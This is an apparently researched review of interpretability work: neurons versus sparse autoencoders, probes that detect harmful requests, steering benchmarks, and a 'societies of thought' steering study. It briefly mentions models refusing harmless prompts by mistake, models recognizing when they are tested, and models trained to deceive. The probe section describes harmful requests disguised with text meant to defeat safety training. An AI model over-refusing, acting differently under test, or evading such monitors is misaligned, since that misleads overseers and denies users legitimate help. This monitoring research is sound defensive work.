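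Tigges and colleagues described the neurons using AI agents that could run their own experiments. A judge model given a description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate strong activations token by token. Replacing the neuron with this simulation undid 73 percent of the reversible damage from removing it. The researchers also used the descriptions to produce text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

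Random text is an easy comparison because it usually has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. Cammarata's essay includes a stricter test on 200 random neurons, in which agents wrote some texts that should activate the neuron and others that were close in meaning but should not. DeepTech深科技 reports that, among the descriptions that could be evaluated, 76 percent of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, and that 11 percent of the near misses also activated it. But an agent that writes examples from a description cannot discover a function that the description leaves out.

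testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which texts Goodfire's results rest on. The post suggests trying harder material, such as patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, nonsense text, and prompts designed to defeat its safety training.

Tigges and colleagues included random directions as a baseline in their analysis of modes. This control matters because Korznikov and colleagues had found that SAEs with random parts could score almost as well on interpretation as fully trained ones. But random directions are a weak baseline, and researchers choosing a method need to know how neurons compare with trained SAE latents.

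### The residual stream

Goodfire's evidence concerns MLPs, whereas Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream, as did many later researchers. The residual stream has no neurons, so finding that MLP neurons are readable doesn't remove the reason for using SAEs there.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. She thinks superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP does. On this view, Cammarata could be right about neurons while the superposition hypothesis still holds for the residual stream.

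Compression in the residual stream would also make connections between neurons harder to trace, even if every neuron were perfectly readable. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe this problem in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, although they still treat neurons as polysemantic. Units communicate through the residual stream, which has too few dimensions to keep all their connections separate, so two units that never work together can have a large weight between them and look related.

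Neurons explain part of the residual stream, because each adds a known direction to it. Shone and Dunlap found that these directions keep roughly the same meaning across most layers. Attention modules, which have no such neurons, add the rest of the stream. In *Thinking in Silico*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says he considers MLPs fairly tractable already but expects researchers to use other methods for the residual stream and attention.

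### Comparing neurons with latents

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons and SAE latents on the same task, in which Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". The researchers ranked neurons and latents by their influence on this preference, kept the most influential, and replaced the others with their average values. About 200 neurons reproduced the preference almost completely, and neurons did about as well as latents from Llama Scope's SAEs for MLP outputs. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they tested SAEs against the coordinates of the MLP's output, where the contributions of different neurons are already mixed. Circuits built from those coordinates had to be about 100 times as large as circuits built from neurons.

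Grammar may be an especially favourable case for reading neurons directly. In another Goodfire study, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in the same model that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Removing all six usually changed the prediction a great deal, but removing any one had almost no effect because the others compensated, so the group is the useful unit for studying this behaviour.

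Shilov and colleagues found this group and thousands of others by searching ten million prompts for neurons that repeatedly influenced predictions together. Groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 percent of new prompts, compared with 3 percent for a random baseline. They accounted for the contributions of at least twelve layers on 3.3 percent of new prompts. The method may have missed many groups, but these results don't yet show that small sets of neurons explain most of what the model does.

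A broader comparison would train SAEs or transcoders on the same MLP and match them with neurons on the number of active units or the rise in loss. The same agents would then describe both from the same texts and be tested on the same near misses. Without these controls, some of the apparent improvement in neurons since 2023 may come from better describers, which would help with latents too. Neurons would start with an advantage because they need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error.

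The comparison should also include practical tasks. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. At detecting harmful text, neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

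## Detecting harmful requests, compared with simpler methods

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built Gemma Scope, compared SAEs with trained classifiers in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the work in an informal post. They reasoned that a valuable tool should at least help with a task that people outside interpretability care about. They chose detecting harmful requests of kinds absent from the detector's training data, because they thought SAEs might have an advantage there.

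The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted to do harm or enable it, whether or not the model would refuse. For training, the harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The team then added text to some harmful requests to try to get past the model's safety training. They also placed some harmful requests inside innocent tasks, such as counting the words in the request, which made the prompt as a whole harmless.

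This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples of the same kinds. A shifted set of 3,850 more examples came from other collections and used other disguises. It included harmless prompts that look toxic and that models often refuse by mistake.

### Why the team expected SAEs to generalize

The team compared dense and sparse probes on activations from layer 20. The dense probe is an ordinary linear probe that uses every number in the activation, while the sparse probe uses only a few SAE latents.

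A dense probe can combine many faint patterns, including some that hold only in the training data, such as a quirk of punctuation. The team assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that the SAE had a latent or a small group of latents for each. A sparse probe could then use the latents for those concepts and few others. The team didn't expect it to beat the dense probe on familiar kinds of prompt, but thought it might on the shifted set.

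The dense probe instead generalized better than the probes on SAE latents. The team measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the shifted set. A probe on the best single latent could not fit even the training examples. A probe on about 20 latents could, and it was nearly perfect on new prompts of the same kinds but did distinctly worse on the shifted set.

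The SAEs might have been poorly suited to the task. Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on the model's own conversations. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed about half the gap to the dense probe. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data did no better, and neither did adding the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning data.

A probe with 20 latents could fall short because 20 are too few or because the SAE has lost information the probe needs. To check for lost information, the team trained linear probes on the SAE's whole reconstruction, with no limit on latents. These probes fell short of a probe on the real activations by the following amounts.

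| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kinds | Shifted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The SAE's reconstruction kept nearly all the information needed to separate familiar prompts, but lost some that would have helped with unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues suggested several reasons why the sparse probes did poorly. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. People may also define it too loosely, although the dense probe's success on the shifted set makes that less likely. The SAE may have missed some of the relevant concepts or learned them in a distorted form. It may also represent misleading cues as cleanly as the real concept, in which case limiting the number of latents wouldn't stop a probe from relying on those cues. The team suspected a mixture of these reasons,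 and was no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a dense probe at this task.

### Question marks in the training data

In an early version of the test, the team had found that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Some of the Alpaca prompts were questions, while all the harmful prompts were instructions, so a probe could do well by detecting question marks rather than harmful content. The two collections also differed in formatting, such as in how often prompts ended with a bracket.

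The team removed these differences before the final comparison, which also helped the dense probe. If the SAE hadn't revealed them, the dense probe might have learned them as cues and done worse on the shifted set. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone, but accepted that other methods might have revealed them. The final scores therefore understate what the SAE contributed.

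### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning research on understanding and improving SAEs. They no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. But they did not think SAEs useless or want everyone to stop working on them. They would keep SAEs as one tool among several, especially for investigating puzzling behaviour, and might return to fundamental research if someone made progress on SAEs' main faults.

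The team said its own result alone would not have made it change direction. Other researchers had recently found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods on a wide range of probing tasks, at steering, and at removing chosen knowledge from a model. The team next planned to compare models with one another, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason before answering.

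By the end of 2025 the change had broadened. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move away from reverse-engineering whole models and towards problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. Google DeepMind now advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and to design new ones only when those fail. In a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who leads the DeepMind team, pointed to Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognizes tests, in which simple steering worked better than complex methods. He also told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes".

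The team still released Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues explain that many researchers had begun using SAEs to study how models carry out complex behaviours in several steps.

### Probing on 113 datasets

A single task might happen to suit dense probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) covers 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a named athlete plays basketball, and whether one sentence follows logically from another. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also worked on this study, so it is not fully independent of DeepMind's.

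For each task, the researchers ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B and took the activation at the last token. To build an SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, and fitted a classifier to those. They compared it with five standard methods applied to the activation itself, including logistic regression, the usual linear probe.

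For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method that did best on validation data and then measured its performance on test data. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options. Trying many SAEs and reporting whichever did best on the test data would have made SAEs look better than they are. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance was slightly lower than when SAE probes were excluded. A method can do best on validation data by luck and then do worse on new examples.

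The researchers had expected this, since an SAE loses information and a dense probe with enough data needs little help. They thought SAEs might do better when learning was hard, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, or flipped up to half the labels. On average, SAE probes gave no improvement in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

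One of those tasks was detecting the phrase "living room". A single latent identified it with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, where the latent did not respond to the phrase at all. The latent's description was "mentions of living rooms", so a reader could not tell from it that the latent worked mainly in English. By contrast, the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet had fired in every language that Templeton and colleagues tried.

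Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in a test that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues used these activations, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent, but the competing probe still saw only the last token. The share fell to 8.7 percent when they added a baseline that learned which tokens to attend to across the whole text. Newer SAE designs did slightly better than older ones, but the trend was not statistically significant.

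The SAEs were again useful for inspecting data. In a task of telling whether a person or ChatGPT had written a text, a latent for punctuation scored 0.82. The AI texts ended in a full stop more often, and the human texts in a space. Another latent responded to ungrammatical sentences and often conflicted with the labels in CoLA, a standard set of sentences marked as grammatical or not. Many of those labels looked wrong. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, a majority vote of three language models differed from 25 percent of the labels. Where the two differed, this latent matched the vote considerably better than logistic regression did.

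Logistic regression could lead to the same discoveries, though. When the researchers ran the probe for AI writing over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. Kantamneni and Engels write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that SAEs made such discoveries much easier in practice, because Neuronpedia already had descriptions and examples for the latents. They also think a misleading cue might go unnoticed in a dense probe if it was only the second or third most important thing the probe had learned.

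A commenter on their post objected that even an ideal SAE might do worse in this comparison. The researchers used one layer for every task, and the model may represent some concepts at other layers. For some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, it may have no single feature. A dense probe can still combine many weakly related features, while a sparse probe can use only a few. This is a good reason not to treat the test as a measure of whether SAEs find the model's own features, but it doesn't help someone who wants a detector. A reply to the comment noted that SAEs are much less useful in practice if they capture the model's concepts but not the ones people need.

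### Steering and detection in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering as well as detection on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had an SAE latent that supposedly represented it. GPT-4o mini wrote texts containing each concept, and the methods that needed labelled data received 144 examples. The detection test also included texts that used a related word in a different sense.

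For steering, each model had to follow ordinary instructions while bringing the concept into its answers. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. This penalizes a model that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question.

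| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent matched by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training only a small set of added weights. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detection and steering. The difference in means is the average activation on texts with a concept minus the average on texts without it.

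The SAE's low detection score reflects the quality of the descriptions as much as that of the latents. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to find the best latent for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the other methods. They acknowledge that automated descriptions often focus on particular tokens and miss more abstract meanings.

Better detectors did not steer the model better. The latents chosen with labelled examples steered slightly worse than the original ones, and linear probes, which were among the best detectors, steered worse than either. Most methods that edit activations steered badly, so poor steering is not specific to SAEs. Prompting also has an advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions.

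### Choosing latents by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that researchers had been choosing the wrong latents for steering. Some latents mainly detect patterns in the input, and others mainly influence what the model writes next. In a sample from every layer of the two Gemma models, few latents did both well. Those that detect input patterns were most common in early layers, and those that influence output were most common in late layers.

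To find latents that affect the output, they calculate from the model's weights which 20 tokens a latent's direction should promote. They then give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", amplify the latent strongly, and measure how likely the best-ranked of those tokens becomes. This measurement, called the output score, requires one pass through the model and no labelled data.

A latent in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" but had an output score close to zero. Amplifying it slightly did not steer the text, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 that promoted the word "hair" had an output score of 0.81. When Arad and colleagues amplified it moderately, the model continued "She saw a" with a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

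They then repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma 2 9B, dropping latents with output scores below 0.1. The figures for the other methods come from Wu and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE, reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, filtered by output score | 0.546 | 0.470 |

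Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it appeared before they filtered out any latents. They suggest this may be because they sampled different instructions or because the language model's scores are unstable. Compared with their own unfiltered run, filtering improved the score by 86 percent at layer 20 and 21 percent at layer 31. The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose latent failed the test, whereas the other methods had to steer towards all of them. The result shows that some latents steer well and that a quick test can find them, but it doesn't show that an SAE can steer towards whatever concept a user asks for.

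Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automated descriptions with human labels. They matched latents to the tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With the best-matching pairs, SAE steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score for several sites, though it stayed below prompting. They also used the output score to select latents, but leaving it out made only a modest difference. Poor labels may therefore explain as much of AxBench's result as the lack of a test for effects on the output.

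Labelled data is not enough to determine which latents to use, however. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering towards it. Because of feature splitting, other latents with directions similar to that of a probe for the behaviour can work about as well.

### Known and unknown concepts

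Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a distinction that would reconcile these failures with the successes of SAEs elsewhere. In the tests by DeepMind, Kantamneni and colleagues, and AxBench, the researcher starts with a concept and tries to detect it or steer towards it. In other work, such as hypothesis generation, the researcher looks for concepts that answer a question, such as which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are especially useful for finding unknown concepts, even if other methods are better at acting on known ones.

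Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a close relative of SAEs to study how a language model writes rhymes. The model wrote a line ending in "grab it", then one ending in "rabbit". Before it began the second line, units for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active, which suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme in advance. Further experiments in which the researchers intervened on the model supported this.

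This distinction explains most of the negative results. An SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information about a concept than the activation it came from, so it adds little to a probe trained on enough labelled data. A prompt is an obvious way to steer a model towards a concept that one can name. Unreliable latents also do more damage in these tasks. If a latent misses some harmful requests, a detector that relies on it misses them too. When researchers are searching for hypotheses, they only need the latent to give them an idea, which they can then check by labelling the data without the SAE.

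The question marks in DeepMind's training data also fit this account, since nobody had thought to look for them. But Kantamneni and colleagues also found the punctuation cue with logistic regression, so an SAE is not the only way to make such a discovery. To show that SAEs are better, researchers need to compare them with other methods of discovery, as Kantamneni and colleagues did for probing.

Checking an SAE's suggestions afterwards exposes false discoveries, but it doesn't reveal concepts the SAE missed. The work on Claude 3 Sonnet and the tests with planted features showed that SAEs often have no latent for rare concepts, and searching the latents cannot find a concept that none of them represents.

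Peng, Movva and colleagues do not rule out SAEs for known concepts, and note that results were improving, especially when cost is considered. They also acknowledge the view that the most important problems involve known concepts. Monitoring a chatbot for harmful requests is one such problem, and DeepMind's dense probe was cheaper and more accurate for it.

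## Several perspectives inside one chain of reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely through rewards for correct answers, to work through a problem in writing before answering. The resulting text, called a reasoning trace, often reads like an argument, full of questions, objections and changes of mind. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose that these exchanges help explain why reasoning models get more answers right. They tested part of this idea by using an SAE to strengthen a latent linked to conversation and measuring the effect on accuracy.

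A "society of thought" is text from a single model in which several perspectives question and correct one another. The idea comes from research on people. Groups with varied expertise often solve problems better than individuals do, and the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have argued that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with others.

### Scoring traces for conversation

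Kim and colleagues collected 8,262 problems from six benchmarks covering logic, mathematics, science and following instructions. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which come from the same base models but were trained only to follow instructions. They prompted the instruction-tuned models to reason step by step to get reasoning traces from them too.

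An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four behaviours in each trace. A question-and-answer sequence is a question followed later by its answer. A perspective shift is a move to a different idea, assumption or approach. A conflict of perspectives is a disagreement or correction, such as "Wait, that can't be right". A reconciliation combines conflicting views.

To check the judge, the researchers compared its counts with those of GPT-5.2 and a human rater. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge averaged 0.86 with GPT-5.2 and 0.72 with the human across the four behaviours. Agreement with the human was lowest on question-and-answer sequences, at 0.63.

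| Behaviour | Average per trace, DeepSeek-R1 | Average per trace, DeepSeek-V3 | Adjusted difference, R1 and V3 | Adjusted difference, QwQ and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 6.7 | 3.1 | 34.5 points | 45.9 points |
| Perspective shift | 3.5 | 1.1 | 21.3 points | 37.8 points |
| Conflict of perspectives | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 points | 29.3 points |
| Reconciliation | 2.0 | 0.6 | 19.1 points | 34.4 points |

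The adjusted differences are in the percentage of traces that contain a behaviour more than once. They compare models on the same problem and allow for the length of the trace, since any behaviour is more likely to appear in a longer trace. Most of the differences are large, but DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 show no statistically significant difference in conflict. The evidence therefore supports the claim that traces from DeepSeek-R1, the larger of the two reasoning models, contain more questions and changes of approach than their length would predict, but not more disagreement.

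The definitions are also broad enough to cover someone working alone. In one annotated trace, a small model solving a number puzzle suggests "another approach", works out a sum and writes that the result is not 14. The judge recorded a question-and-answer sequence, a perspective shift and a conflict of perspectives in this one attempt. It also recorded one case each of verification and backtracking, which the researchers class separately as "cognitive" behaviours. Agreement between judges shows that they apply the definitions consistently, but it does not show that the behaviour is social.

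The judge also labelled each trace using a 1950 scheme for describing how people interact in small groups. DeepSeek-R1's traces contained 2.7 requests for information on average, while DeepSeek-V3's contained almost none. Traces from reasoning models also contained many more "negative emotional roles", but nearly all of these were disagreement or "tension", which includes expressing uncertainty. Antagonism, which lowers someone's status, and solidarity, which raises it, are the roles that most clearly need another person, and both averaged close to zero in every model.

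Conversational behaviours were more common on harder problems. On the hardest graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 7.1 perspective shifts and 6.6 conflicts per trace, compared with 1.5 and 0.5 on simple true-or-false expressions. These averages are not adjusted for trace length, and hard problems usually produce longer traces.

### Counting the voices in a trace

The judge also counted the perspectives in each trace, answered a ten-question personality test on behalf of each one, described each perspective's expertise, and assigned every passage to one of them. Based on the researchers' charts, it found about 2.9 perspectives per trace in the reasoning models and 1.4 in the others.

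In a DeepSeek-R1 trace about a chemical synthesis, the judge identified five perspectives. One was a sceptical checker with the lowest possible score for agreeableness and the highest for conscientiousness, and another recalled similar reactions. On the same problem, DeepSeek-V3 produced a trace with one perspective and got the wrong answer. Across all the problems, the perspectives in reasoning models' traces varied more in expertise and in every personality trait except conscientiousness, which varied less, than those in non-reasoning models' traces. Kim and colleagues note that studies of human teams have found a similar pattern in successful groups.

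The researchers tested the judge on transcripts of 1,196 public debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true number. It assigned 82 percent of the words to the right speaker in debates with two speakers and 69 percent in those with four. The variety of expertise it inferred correlated at 0.55 with the variety in the speakers' biographies. They report no similar check of the personality scores against real people.

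Every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show how many perspectives the judge would find in one person's working notes. That case is more relevant because the dispute is over whether a trace contains several voices or one. The judge's instructions also listed words such as "wait" and "actually", and shifts from calculating to checking, as possible signs of a new perspective, so a trace with many corrections is likely to get a high count however the model produced it. Running the judge on recordings of people solving problems aloud and alone would give a baseline.

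### How much of the accuracy advantage this explains

Kim and colleagues used a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions, to estimate how much of the reasoning models' higher accuracy passes through these social behaviours. They report more than 20 percent in the full study but over 60 percent in an abstract on Google's research site (Kim, Evans and Lai, 2026). The abstract of *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* in the listings of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, gives no percentage.

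The supplement to the full study may explain the gap. It lists an effect of 0.07 through social behaviours and 0.01 through social behaviours that encourage cognitive ones. For the part of the advantage that the measured behaviours do not explain, it gives 0.06 in the text and 0.253 in a table. Social behaviours account for about 57 percent of the sum of these three values with 0.06, and about 24 percent with 0.253. The stated total of 0.26 matches neither sum.

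The estimates for individual behaviours fit the theory less well than the total does. Each extra question-and-answer sequence was associated with 0.9 percentage points higher accuracy, but each extra perspective shift or conflict was associated with 0.6 points lower accuracy. The largest positive estimate, 2 points, was for positive emotional roles, which in these traces were mostly agreement. Agreement may result from success, since a model is more likely to write "Yes, that works" once it has found the answer. Conflict may likewise be more common when a model is struggling. Regressions on finished traces cannot show which came first, so the researchers next used an intervention.

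### Choosing latent 30939

Kim and colleagues ran the intervention on DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a much smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They used an existing SAE with 32,768 latents for the residual stream at layer 15. It had been trained on SlimPajama, a general dataset for training language models, rather than on reasoning traces.

They first looked for latents associated with conversation. For each latent, they gathered about 50 passages on which it fired strongly, and a smaller Gemini model judged whether each passage was conversational. A latent's conversation ratio is the share of its passages judged conversational. They kept latents that had a ratio above 50 percent and fired within the first four tokens of a sentence at least half the time.

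From these candidates they picked latent 30939 by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro had described it as "a discourse marker for surprise, realization, or acknowledgment", and it fires on words such as "Oh!" in conversation. Its conversation ratio of 65.7 percent put it in the top 1 percent of latents, and it was active on 0.016 percent of tokens. They chose it because conversation researchers treat surprise as a sign that someone's perspective is changing.

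The conversation ratio describes where a latent fires but doesn't show what it represents. "Oh!" is common in dialogue, so a latent for that word would have a high ratio even if it had nothing to do with tracking speakers. About a third of the passages for latent 30939 were not conversational, and the ratio leaves out weaker activations. The ratio also doesn't predict the effect of amplifying the latent. Arad and colleagues found the same limitation in labels based on input text.

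### Steering on number puzzles

The researchers steered the model along the direction of latent 30939 at every token while it worked on 1,024 Countdown puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few numbers and a target, and the model must reach the target with basic arithmetic, using each number only once. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Steering strengths of 15 and −15 lowered accuracy, so the researchers limited the analysis to strengths from −10 to 10.

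The model solved 27.1 percent of the puzzles without steering, 54.8 percent at a steering strength of 10, and 23.8 percent at −10. The LLM judge also counted the conversational behaviours and four kinds of problem-solving behaviour: verification (checking a result against the target), backtracking (abandoning one attempt for another), subgoal setting (breaking the problem into parts), and backward chaining (working back from the target).

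| Change from the unsteered model | Strength −10 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −3.3 points | 27.7 points |
| Questions and answers per trace | −0.8 | 2.2 |
| Perspective shifts per trace | −1.0 | 1.2 |
| Conflicts per trace | −1.3 | 1.1 |
| Reconciliations per trace | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Verifications per trace | −2.3 | 5.8 |
| Backtracking per trace | −1.1 | 0.9 |
| Subgoals per trace | −0.2 | 0.6 |
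| Backward chaining per trace | −0.4 | 0.8 |

The accuracy gain at strength 10 is far too large to be chance. The loss at −10 is much less certain, because the two scores differ by less than two standard errors if treated as independent samples. Every behaviour still moved in the expected direction at both strengths. The biggest change was in verification, which on a puzzle like this usually means noticing that an attempt has missed the target.

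Kim and colleagues then split the gain into an indirect effect, which passes through the four problem-solving behaviours, and a direct effect, which does not. The indirect effect was 0.066 and the direct effect 0.228, so the measured behaviours account for about 22 percent of the total. Kim and colleagues suggest that conversation also helps the model explore possible solutions more effectively. But the direct effect is only the part of the gain that the four counts don't explain, so it would include the effect of anything else that steering changed.

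Steering seems to have changed how much the model wrote. In the researchers' example, the puzzle is to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. The unsteered trace is a short paragraph in which the model uses numbers not in the puzzle and ends with a wrong answer. The steered trace runs to many paragraphs, even with a long stretch of failed attempts cut by the researchers, and several paragraphs begin with "Wait". The model eventually finds (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) and checks it.

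On this kind of puzzle, a longer trace lets the model try more combinations, and it can check whether each one is correct. The researchers adjusted for length when they compared the conversational behaviours, but not when they reported the rise from 27.1 to 54.8 percent. They cite earlier work in which longer traces alone did not account for reasoning models' gains. To apply that argument here, they would need to make the unsteered model write equally long traces by some other method.

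The two traces also differ in style. The steered one opens with "Okay, so I have this problem", much like DeepSeek-R1's usual traces, while the unsteered one reads like an ordinary chatbot's explanation. Steering may have returned the model to a way of reasoning it had already learned from DeepSeek-R1 but that the prompt didn't bring out. This would still be an interesting use for the latent, but the doubled accuracy would then depend on a poor starting point.

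### What the steering was compared with

Kim and colleagues ran controls to check whether an unrelated latent would have helped just as much. They randomly drew 300 latents that had an above-average conversation ratio and tended to fire near the start of a sentence, and another 300 with a below-average ratio. They steered with each latent on 16 puzzles, at twice its highest recorded activation.

The conversational group did better than the other group by 4.2 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. This is the broadest evidence for the theory in the steering experiments, because it doesn't depend on a single latent. But latent 30939 alone improved accuracy by 27.7 points, far more than either group did. Most of that gain must come from something that conversational latents don't generally share.

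Even the 4.2 points have another possible explanation. The researchers required the conversational latents to fire near the start of sentences but describe no such requirement for the others. Latents that fire there may be better at prompting a new line of thought, whether or not they are related to conversation. With only 16 puzzles per latent, each latent's score is also uncertain by more than 10 points, so we can't tell from the controls how many other latents would work as well as 30939.

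The study reports no comparison with simpler ways of getting the same effect. The researchers could have inserted "Oh!" or "Wait" into the unsteered trace at intervals, asked the model in the prompt to question its own work, or steered with a direction found without an SAE, such as the difference in means between conversational and other text. Both prompting and difference-in-means steering had beaten SAE latents in AxBench. The experiment therefore shows only that this direction helps one small model with one kind of puzzle. It does not show whether the SAE was needed to find the direction, or whether the benefit comes from conversation or from words that lead the model to try again. Other researchers have tested the second question directly.

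### Personality and expertise latents

Kim and colleagues also used the SAE to look for signs of multiple perspectives inside the model. A Gemini model used the automated descriptions on Neuronpedia to classify 5,455 of the 32,768 latents as related to personality and 15,436 as related to expertise. The researchers then counted how many different latents of each kind were active over a whole trace.

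Steering at a strength of 10 activated about 316 more personality latents and 391 more expertise latents than were active without steering, after adjusting for trace length. It also spread activity more evenly across the latents. Kim and colleagues take this as support for the judge-based finding that conversational traces draw on more varied perspectives. In a separate test, they ran existing traces through Llama 3.1 8B and found that traces from DeepSeek-R1 activated a wider range of both kinds of latent than traces from three instruction-tuned models.

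This evidence depends on the descriptions being right, and the study's own lists suggest that many are not. Latent 26139 is described as "phrases related to social interaction and community engagement" in the list of personality latents, but as "mathematical concepts related to integers and their properties" in the list of expertise latents. Latent 14476 is described as emotional themes in stories in one list and as quantities and their units in the other. The figures for each latent are identical in both lists. The mathematical descriptions are much more plausible, since the model was solving arithmetic puzzles. Yet the researchers use both latents among their three examples of personality latents becoming more active.

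Other entries are hard to connect with any perspective. The personality list includes a latent for gambling and casinos, and the expertise list includes one for alternative medicine, which became more active on the number puzzles. The researchers also counted any activation above zero, so they applied the descriptions to weak activations as well as strong ones.

The two categories together cover 64 percent of the latents in the SAE. Kim and colleagues give no figure for the other 36 percent, so steering may have activated a wider range of latents of every kind. This could happen because a trace that tries more approaches covers more varied content. They also don't make clear whether the recorded activations still included the steering vector. If so, the vector would have changed the readings of every latent whose template overlaps with it.

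### Training on dialogues and monologues

The remaining evidence comes from training and doesn't involve an SAE. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small base model, on Countdown puzzles using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. Nine-tenths of the reward was for a correct answer and one-tenth was for the right format, with none for conversation.

Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 percent. Question-and-answer sequences and conflicts of perspective became more common as accuracy rose. Perspective shifts increased until about step 160 and then declined, while reconciliation hardly changed. Kim and colleagues conclude that models develop conversational behaviour because it helps them find correct answers. Since the judge's definitions cover trying a combination, rejecting it and trying another, some of the increase could be the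 model learning to search.

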